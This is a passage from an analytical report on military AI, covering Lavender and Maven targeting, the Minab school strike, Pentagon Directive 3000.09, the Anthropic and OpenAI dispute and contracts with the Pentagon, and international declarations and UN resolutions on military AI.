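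Ynetnews also reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that it was 90% accurate, after which the military approved its extensive use. If the unit sampled only people Lavender had marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. If the 90% instead described accuracy across the whole population, a much larger share of those marked would be civilians. For example, in a population of one million that included 30,000 militants, a system that classified 90% of each group correctly would mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 civilians. A list of 37,000 fits the first reading better. Either way, the unit's own analysts decided which predictions counted as correct.

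The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In April 2024 they told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database". That June they published a fuller reply, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which they updated in October 2026.

| Point in dispute | Officers quoted by +972 | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores people and proposes targets | Organizes and cross-references existing intelligence |
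| What a listing means | Officers could adopt the lists without checking the underlying intelligence | A listing alone can never make someone a target |
| What the reviewer does | Often confirms only that the person is male | Examines the intelligence independently, then an intelligence officer must approve |
| Who decides on the strike | An officer, after about 20 seconds | An operational commander, after assessing that particular strike |
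| Attacks on homes | The military tracked people in order to hit them at home | No policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes |

The IDF denies that its software selects targets autonomously, while the officers described people approving the software's targets with little thought. The IDF describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did, so the accounts could both be accurate if units didn't follow those procedures properly. It is harder to reconcile the IDF's statement to *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" with the account of the Unit 8200 officer, who had described such a system fourteen months earlier. That system may not be Lavender, but neither of the IDF's statements mentions it.

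The IDF's published reply to the main allegation omits figures that could answer it, such as how long analysts spend on a suggestion and how many they reject. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy, but that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them.

### Maven in the war on Iran

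The Maven Smart System, supplied by the American company Palantir, is a command platform that, among other functions, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) explains that the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Hudson, citing Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

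"Supported" could mean that Maven found the target, or only that officers viewed it on Maven's map after finding it some other way. So it doesn't follow that Maven recommended nearly every target.

The number of strikes on the first day is also a poor guide to how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, and planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war well in advance. Preparing early is risky, though, because a building's use may change before the attack.

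Former officials cited by O'Connor say the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have mistaken speed and scale for military success.

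### The Minab school strike

On 28 February a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that an American airstrike hit the school and was a war crime. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility when The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported on changes to its procedures. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but a related intelligence review ran late, according to a CNN story in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

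Claims about AI's role come from the press. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. According to other reports citing US officials, the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

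David Petraeus, a retired American general, also said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since nobody has alleged that Maven launched the weapon. But his remark does not establish what that person saw or whether anyone compared the target with recent images.

Even if Bloomberg's report is correct, it isn't clear what "recommended" means. Maven may have picked out the site by analysing fresh data, or it may have passed on an old entry from a list that people had compiled. In that case, officers working from paper files might have bombed the same school. Maven could still have contributed by ranking the site highly, or by helping to produce so many targets that nobody had time to recheck this one. Only the inquiry's evidence could show which of these happened, so it isn't yet known whether a recommendation from AI caused the deaths at Minab.

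US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. Using more AI makes sense if stale data caused the failure, because software can compare thousands of old records with new images. But it also gives the same officers another machine output to trust. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

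### What a person's approval adds

As described, none of these systems meets the UN characterization, because the programs contain no weapon and a person decides before anything fires. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, agrees that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapon systems.

The definition is based on the assumption that an error is less likely to end in an attack if a person can refuse. That is true only if the person has information besides the software's output, has enough time to use it, and is free to say no. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure "to provide more targets", which leaves little reason to spend an hour on a doubtful case.

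Automation bias also weakens human review. Human Rights Watch cites studies, some of them on military tools, in which people scrutinized automated outputs less closely and kept relying on them even when other information contradicted them. These studies give good reason to suspect that reviewers of targets in Gaza or Iran missed errors, but they don't measure how often. An army could measure this by adding known errors to its target list and counting how many its analysts catch. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a test for these systems.

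The number of names probably didn't force officers to check each one so quickly. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. In slightly less time, 200 analysts working 40-hour weeks could spend an hour on each name. The Israeli directorate has hundreds of people, though they had other work and the names would not have arrived at a steady rate. If the officers' account is true, the checks were that short largely because the military chose to strike quickly.

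If reviewers approve almost everyone above the threshold, the officer who set it has in effect decided who becomes a target. Lowering the threshold by a few points could add thousands of people. This resembles the use of an autonomous weapon, where people decide in advance and in general terms what kind of target to attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the Israeli case to argue that such software can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term "decision support" with some reluctance, because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement when it may weaken it.

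Even a more accurate targeting tool can lead to more mistakes if it makes many more attacks possible. For example, an army that halves its error rate and strikes ten times as many targets will make five times as many errors. The IDF says its tools reduce errors by bringing relevant intelligence to the analyst's attention. That is plausible. People also make mistakes without software, and nobody has published an error rate for manual targeting to compare with Lavender's 10%.

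The gap between recommendation and attack may also shrink. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes in which decision-support software connects directly to fire control and cues the weapon for its user. A person still approves the shot, so a government could go on calling this decision support. Blanchard and Bruun recommend examining how a system connects to weapons and who has authority to approve its outputs, as well as what the software does. This would be a better test than whether a person is involved, although outsiders would find it harder to check.

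### The rules that apply to every attack

IHL requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. It also prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human Rights Watch concludes that if Israeli forces harmed civilians by acting on Lavender's or the Gospel's output without enough scrutiny, they violated these rules and may have committed war crimes. The UN mission reached its finding on Minab even though Maven is not an autonomous weapon.

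Article 57 of Additional Protocol I is the most relevant provision for target lists. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Wolf thinks this duty is probably also customary law, which would bind them anyway.

Wolf uses the reports on Lavender, without assuming they are true, to show that an army can verify targets long before an operator sees a name. Commanders first decide whom they may lawfully attack, such as members of a particular armed group. They then choose how to sort people into members and non-members. Soldiers could judge face to face, analysts could read files, or software could do the sorting. Next, someone selects the traits that count as signs of membership. After the sorting, operators still have to identify and locate the individual.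 In Wolf's view, the duty to take precautions applies at every stage.

For Lavender, the duty to take precautions could mean no longer treating a change of phone as a sign of membership in an armed group once civilians have fled, or raising the threshold for marking someone as a target. For Where's Daddy?, it could mean confirming from another source that the person carrying the phone is the person on the list. These steps matter because an operator who has 20 seconds to review a target can't correct for a badly chosen trait. It is less certain that the duty binds the engineer who chose the trait, because Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack".

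How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds, but a commander who waits for a man to come home at night has chosen the time of the attack and could usually have begun checking the man's identity days earlier. If the officers' account is right, it is hard to argue that a 20-second check was everything feasible. If the IDF's account is right, the analyst's independent examination and the commander's assessment would come much closer to meeting the duty.

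Proportionality is a weaker safeguard against bad software. The IDF says, correctly, that proportionality depends on the information available to the commander before the strike, not on the strike's results. But decision-support systems supply some of that information. If a phone-tracking map shows a crowded block as empty, a commander may reasonably expect few deaths and break no rule by attacking. The duty of precaution still requires commanders to try to get the facts right, but it is hard to prove that a commander should have distrusted the map.

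Human rights law is involved as well as IHL, because it protects privacy. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel violated that law in gathering much of the data behind these tools. This objection concerns how Israel built the tools, so it would apply even to a target list with no mistakes.

### The dispute over Article 36 review

Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, which clearly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun think it is less clear whether decision-support systems need this review, especially components such as critical software, and note that governments have not addressed the question systematically.

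The ICRC would include much of this software in Article 36 reviews. It regards decision support as a "means" of warfare when it is built into a weapon platform, and as a "method" when it influences how armed forces use weapons. Klaudia Klonowska also argued for reviewing such systems in a 2020 article in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. Human Rights Watch's statement that the Israeli tools "are not military weapons" is compatible with both positions, since Article 36 also covers means and methods of warfare.

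A rule requiring legal review of everything that influences how armies use weapons would also cover weather forecasts, maps and fuel tables, and few governments would agree to that. A narrower rule could cover software whose output officers use to decide whom or what to attack, or to estimate civilian harm. It would include Lavender, the Gospel, the targeting functions of Maven and the Israeli evacuation map, but not a program that orders spare parts.

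Even then, the outcome would depend on what the lawyers examined. A database that cross-references intelligence is lawful in itself, so lawyers who reviewed only the program would probably approve it. They might not approve the whole procedure, which includes the threshold and a check that only confirms the target's sex. Officers can also change the threshold after the review without changing the software.

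Israel and the United States have no duty under Article 36 in any case, because they haven't joined the protocol. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy.

### What the law leaves to each army

International humanitarian law sets rules for attacks but contains few rules for the software used in them. A treaty on decision-support software could add such rules without changing armies' basic duties.

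| Subject | What the law requires | What it doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a target | Everything feasible to verify it | A minimum time, or a number of independent sources |
| Doubt about a person | Presume that the person is a civilian | What score or probability removes the doubt |
| Reliability | Use any technology in compliance with IHL | A testing standard or maximum error rate for the software |
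| Civilian harm | No attack expected to cause excessive harm | How to estimate the number of civilians present |
| Legal review | A check of new weapons, means and methods, for members of the protocol | Whether decision support counts, or any duty to publish the result |
| After an attack | Investigate and suppress violations | A deadline, public findings, or records of what the software recommended |

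Some of this flexibility is sensible. A battery under rocket fire couldn't spend at least an hour reviewing every target, and an army that published its thresholds would help its enemies avoid detection. But an army could meet a testing standard, or record each recommendation and the reviewer's response, without revealing the standard or the records to the enemy.

The missing records matter most when something goes wrong. Blanchard and Bruun warn that investigators may struggle to reconstruct why a system produced a particular output, especially if it contributed early in the targeting cycle. An officer can then blame the software, and the company that made it can blame the officer or the data. Hudson criticizes the Pentagon for not requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. After the Minab strike, the United States could keep using Maven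 while its own inquiry remained unpublished.

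## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and its dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has had rules for its own autonomous weapons since 2012, the year before governments agreed to discuss such weapons at the UN. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive with the same title. Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, led the group that drafted the 2012 version, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

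The Pentagon's autonomy directive is an instruction from the department's leaders to its own staff, not a law passed by Congress, and the department can rewrite it. It sets out how the armed forces must test autonomous weapons and who has to approve them, but doesn't ban them. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, so the 2023 definitions may no longer be current. They still matter because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites the directive's 2023 version by date.

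### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. These weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but a person can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a "human in the loop" and supervised ones as having a "human on the loop".

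Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the missile likely to find only the target they chose.

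The directive is clearer than the UN characterization on two points that divided delegates in Geneva. Under the directive, a "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, so a weapon sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous. The directive also treats a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it decides when to fire, but the UN Chair's proposed wording on the moment of engagement would have covered such a weapon.

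The directive is less clear about the difference between capability and intention. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use. A drone that could choose targets, but whose makers intend it to wait for an operator, seems to fit both definitions. The approval rules mostly follow intention, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the strictest review unless it has a mode in which its makers intend it to act autonomously. A sentence in the 2012 version, missing from the 2023 version, required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that they would not start selecting targets if they lost contact with the operator.

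### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commanders intend, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

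The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment rather than people. The 2023 version added a similar exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic attack, against equipment.

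| Example | Category in the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for radars and attacks without approval | Autonomous | Yes |
| Air-defence battery with an auto-fire mode, protecting a base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Probably not, because of the defensive exemption |
| Tank sight that points out targets to the gunner | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
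| Program that lists targets for a headquarters | Probably not a weapon system | No, and the rest of the directive doesn't apply |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone, or an autonomous cyber tool | Excluded by name | No, and the rest of the directive doesn't apply |

The directive counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. A Patriot battery would therefore count as autonomous even in manual mode, a case the UN text leaves open, although the battery would probably qualify for the defensive exemption anyway. Commanders also need approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

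The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to have lawyers review these weapons. In 2023, Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

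### Software that finds and ranks targets

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, and unguided or manually guided munitions. In 2023 the Pentagon added to this list autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This may only have made an existing limit explicit, since both versions regulate functions in weapon systems.

As a result, the directive can cover or exclude similar software depending on where the armed forces install it. A program in a tank's sight that points out enemy vehicles is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon must test it under realistic conditions, train its users, and ensure that relevant staff can audit its data sources. A program like Maven that sends a list of targets to a headquarters contains no weapon, so these duties probably don't apply to it, though a mistake in the list could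 kill far more people than a mistake in one tank's sight. Connecting such a program to a weapon's fire control might bring it under the directive. That depends largely on how the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a "weapon system", because the directive borrows that definition.

The directive still covers more decision support than the UN characterization does. Adding a confirmation button could take an autonomous weapon outside the UN text, but under the directive it would only make the weapon semi-autonomous. The weapon would no longer need the senior review, but the duties on testing, training and human judgement would still apply.

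Other Pentagon policies apply to AI that isn't a weapon. The department's AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020, call for careful human judgement, less unintended bias, auditable methods, testing over a system's whole life, and a way to switch it off. They apply to Maven as well as to weapons. But they are very general, and they don't set a maximum error rate or specify which official must approve a targeting program. Three memoranda of January 2026 also cover non-weapon AI, but Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes their aim as adopting AI at "wartime speed".

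Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could fill part of this gap. It gave officials 90 days to write a policy on the use of AI in national security systems and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it. The policy and testing methods could set requirements for target-listing software without defining it as a weapon. But the order allows classified testing methods, so outsiders may not be able to see the requirements.

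### What Anthropic refused

By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was running on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used it for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. On 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not allow: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It described the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets.

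Amodei did not object to partly autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine". He thought even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said frontier AI wasn't reliable enough to power them yet. He said neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, and that, to the company's knowledge, the exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models.

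The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and that it had threatened to drop Anthropic, designate the company a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the change. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential at the same time. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon's position was that it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency.

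Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive to blacklist the company from the defence industry. The Pentagon made the supply chain designation on 3 March. Anthropic filed parallel lawsuits in California and Washington, D.C.

On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted a preliminary injunction that blocked all three measures (Chambers, 2026). The Pentagon had argued that online posts by Trump and Hegseth had no legal force and so could not have caused irreparable harm (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026). Lin was not persuaded, and wrote that the record strongly suggested the official reasons were "pretextual" and the real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

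The injunction was temporary and didn't decide who was right about autonomous weapons. The Washington case was still under way at the time. The order by Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means. Lin wrote that if the government was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

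### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February, the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which prohibits using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is less strict. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

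That condition could matter a great deal, because Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgement but allows the Pentagon to field a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once senior officials have approved it. If the Pentagon concludes that no law or policy requires human control over such a weapon, this clause doesn't stop it from using OpenAI's models to direct the weapon. The contract also refers to the 2023 version of the directive and requires testing before deployment, but the Pentagon had already required that of itself.

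| | Anthropic's limits, as Amodei described them | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and operational planning | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Recommending targets to an officer | Not among the two exceptions | Allowed if lawful, with human approval where law or policy requires it |
| Weapons that select and engage targets by themselves | Refused if they take humans out of the loop entirely | Refused where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
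| What could loosen the limit | More reliable models and proper oversight | New law or policy, though OpenAI denies this |

The second row matters most for decision-support systems. Neither company's limit on weapons would prevent a model from proposing targets to an officer, which is the kind of work the military uses Maven for. Maven reportedly ran Claude. OpenAI could argue that its contract covers somewhat more, because the sentence on testing mentions "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" without the word "weapon" and might therefore include a program that points out targets. The Pentagon could answer that the sentence cites a directive that excludes systems that aren't weapons.

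Anthropic's limit may also cover fewer weapons than it appears to. An air-defence battery that fires by itself while its crew watches is autonomous under the directive. But the crew can still stop it, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it doesn't take humans out of the loop "entirely".

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud and controls the safety software around them, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances will work with the government. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't provide. This is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its signals, but less so for a weapon with a good connection, which could receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre. The directive mentions networked defences in which the weapon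 is not at the base it protects. A cloud service is also adequate for producing target lists.

### Who decides what counts as fully autonomous

Under OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon largely decides when a human must be in control, because that requirement depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. OpenAI can watch for violations and says it could terminate the contract if one occurred. But a use that complies with current policy doesn't violate the clause on human control, even if most people would call the weapon fully autonomous.

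OpenAI says the contract locks in the laws and policies of early 2026, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its rules. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that this appears to be wrong. The published wording is also weak support for OpenAI's claim, because it dates the directive only in the sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. Even if the contract did lock in the 2023 directive, that directive permits autonomous weapons after a review.

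OpenAI's surveillance terms show that it and the Pentagon could write a more specific limit when they wanted to. Amodei had objected that the government may legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially bought data, but OpenAI announced no similar change for weapons.

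Amodei's statement defines fully autonomous weapons but names nobody to settle disagreements about the definition. Anthropic could object to a use or refuse to renew a contract, but only if it knows how the military is using Claude. Amodei's remark in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike suggests this is a serious limitation. OpenAI's plan to monitor use with its own staff and software is better in this respect, assuming the Pentagon lets OpenAI see enough.

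A Pentagon working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, and officials must document their reasons when they decide it doesn't. The directive gives suppliers and other outsiders no role in this process.

### Reliability and lawful use

Anthropic's case rests on what it knows, as the developer, about how its models fail. A model that drafts a good operational plan may still be bad at identifying whether a man in a doorway is a combatant. Amodei also argued that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist. He said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work together on making its models more reliable.

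The Pentagon can reply that it already has a way to judge reliability. Its directive requires it to test weapons realistically before fielding them, and it knows far more than a software company about the conditions in which they will operate. That is a good answer if the tests are rigorous and officials don't waive the senior review, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to supply a model for a use the company considers unsafe.

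The government's broader case is about authority, because commanders and elected leaders answer for military decisions and a company's executives don't. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A military that buys models from several companies would also have trouble planning operations if each company prohibited different uses, especially if a supplier could reinterpret its restrictions during a war. This is a strong argument against letting suppliers approve individual operations, which Amodei said Anthropic had never tried to do. It is a weaker argument against two exceptions that both sides know about before they sign, when the Pentagon can still buy elsewhere if it finds them unacceptable.

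"Lawful use" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because many of the detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. A company that accepts all lawful uses is therefore partly accepting whatever the Pentagon later decides. Anthropic's alternative is weak in a different way, because it leaves an important limit on the armed forces to a private contract that can end at any time.

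### The June 2026 order

In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a response to the dispute. The order requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, but they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

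The order could also cause trouble for OpenAI, whose agreement lets it run and update classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. A classifier prevents a use when it blocks a request. The order and the agreement may be compatible if the phrase about the government's knowledge and approval applies to all the actions in the list, because the Pentagon could then approve the safeguards in advance. On a stricter reading, the order would remove the control that OpenAI presents as its best protection.

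The order doesn't define an autonomous weapon, and leaves the revision of Directive 3000.09 to Hegseth. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for a yearly review of the directive. An article from Just Security, published in July while the update was pending, argued that the directive needed no overhaul, only tighter definitions, because people often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a hurried revision could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

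Congress could put some of these limits into law, where neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could change them alone. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A law on authority over lethal force could cover strikes that begin with a target list as well as autonomous weapons. But to change how officers use such lists, it would have to specify what they must check before they approve a target.

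## Declarations that cover all military AI, including logistics

The Pentagon's directive applies to weapon systems, and the UN characterization applies to weapons that act without human intervention. Governments have also adopted documents that apply to almost everything an army does with AI, including ordering spare parts. The United States launched one in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the same year, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Since 2024, the two countries have also sponsored a yearly resolution in the UN General Assembly. None of these documents is legally binding.

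### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

The Political Declaration defines AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. American officials explained that this included decision-support systems and even software for payroll and recruitment, so the definition clearly covers logistics.

Governments that endorse the declaration agree that their armed forces should give each AI system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They also agree that the armed forces should train users to understand each system's limits and the risk of automation bias, and that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence" applications, which include weapons but aren't limited to them.

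Many of these commitments resemble duties in Directive 3000.09. The declaration applies those duties to a program like Maven, which sends targets to a headquarters, but the directive probably doesn't. So for targeting software, the United States has promised other governments more than its own autonomy directive requires. But the commitments are phrased as things states "should" do, nobody checks compliance, and each government decides for itself which applications have high consequences. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most NATO members but not China, Russia or India.

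The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that invited states to write national strategies and principles for military AI. About 60 countries supported it, including the United States and China. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a longer "Blueprint for Action", which names logistical support among the military activities that AI could transform. Its 61 supporters, which no longer included China, agreed to keep people appropriately involved and not to transfer responsibility to machines.

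At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China did. The 35 agreed on 20 principles, which include clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing, training and some sharing of information about national oversight. Support may have fallen partly because the texts became more demanding, but the American government had also changed since Seoul, and the new one has opposed international rules on AI in other forums too.

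### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (79/239, 2024) won far more support than the Political Declaration or any of the REAIM documents. In the First Committee, where member states discuss disarmament, 165 states voted for it and only North Korea and Russia voted against, according to UN Press' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution covers AI in weapons "as well as systems that support military operations", through eleven stages from "pre-design" to decommissioning. It excludes civilian AI.

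The resolution is also unusual because its sponsors aimed it partly at military AI that the autonomous weapons talks leave out. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Secretary-General's resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarizes governments' submissions and lists proposals for rules. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe it in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as the first report by a Secretary-General on the subject.

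But the resolution requires very little of states. Its operative paragraphs mostly encourage them to assess risks, hold discussions and help developing countries. The need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force, appears only in the preamble. The strongest-sounding paragraph affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life of a military AI system. This confirms that military AI isn't exempt from existing law but doesn't extend that law, so an air force that buys a maintenance program has the same legal duties as before.

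A second resolution, 80/58, followed on 1 December 2025. UN Press recorded 167 votes in favour, 5 against (Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and 5 abstentions. The United States had voted for the first resolution but joined Russia in opposing this one, as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025).

| Document | What it covers | What it asks for | Support | Notable absences |
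|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Any military use of AI or autonomy | Testing, training, defined uses, senior oversight where consequences are high | 58 states by November 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Military AI in general | National strategies and principles | About 60 states | Russia, Israel |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Military AI, naming logistical support | Human involvement and responsibility | 61 states | China, Russia |
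| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Military AI in general | 20 principles on command, risk, testing and training | 35 of 85 states attending | United States, China |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | AI in the military domain, at every stage | Assessment, discussion, voluntary assistance | 165 votes | Russia and North Korea voted against |
| Resolution 80/58, 2025 | The same subject | Three days of informal talks | 167 votes | United States, Russia and Israel voted against |

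### What is the military domain?

Informal talks on military AI took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included a session on terminology whose first question was "What is the 'military domain'?" The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on military AI by then.

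The resolutions exclude civilian AI, but they don't specify whether a program's owner, user or purpose makes it military. In logistics, the same program may serve both sides. An air force may use much the same maintenance software as an airline, and an army may ship its ammunition through a commercial port, where the port's program sets the order in which vessels unload. Nobody has had much reason to settle the question while the resolutions impose no duties. If governments ever attach a testing requirement or an export restriction to military AI, they will argue over the definition as hard as they have argued over "select" and "engage".

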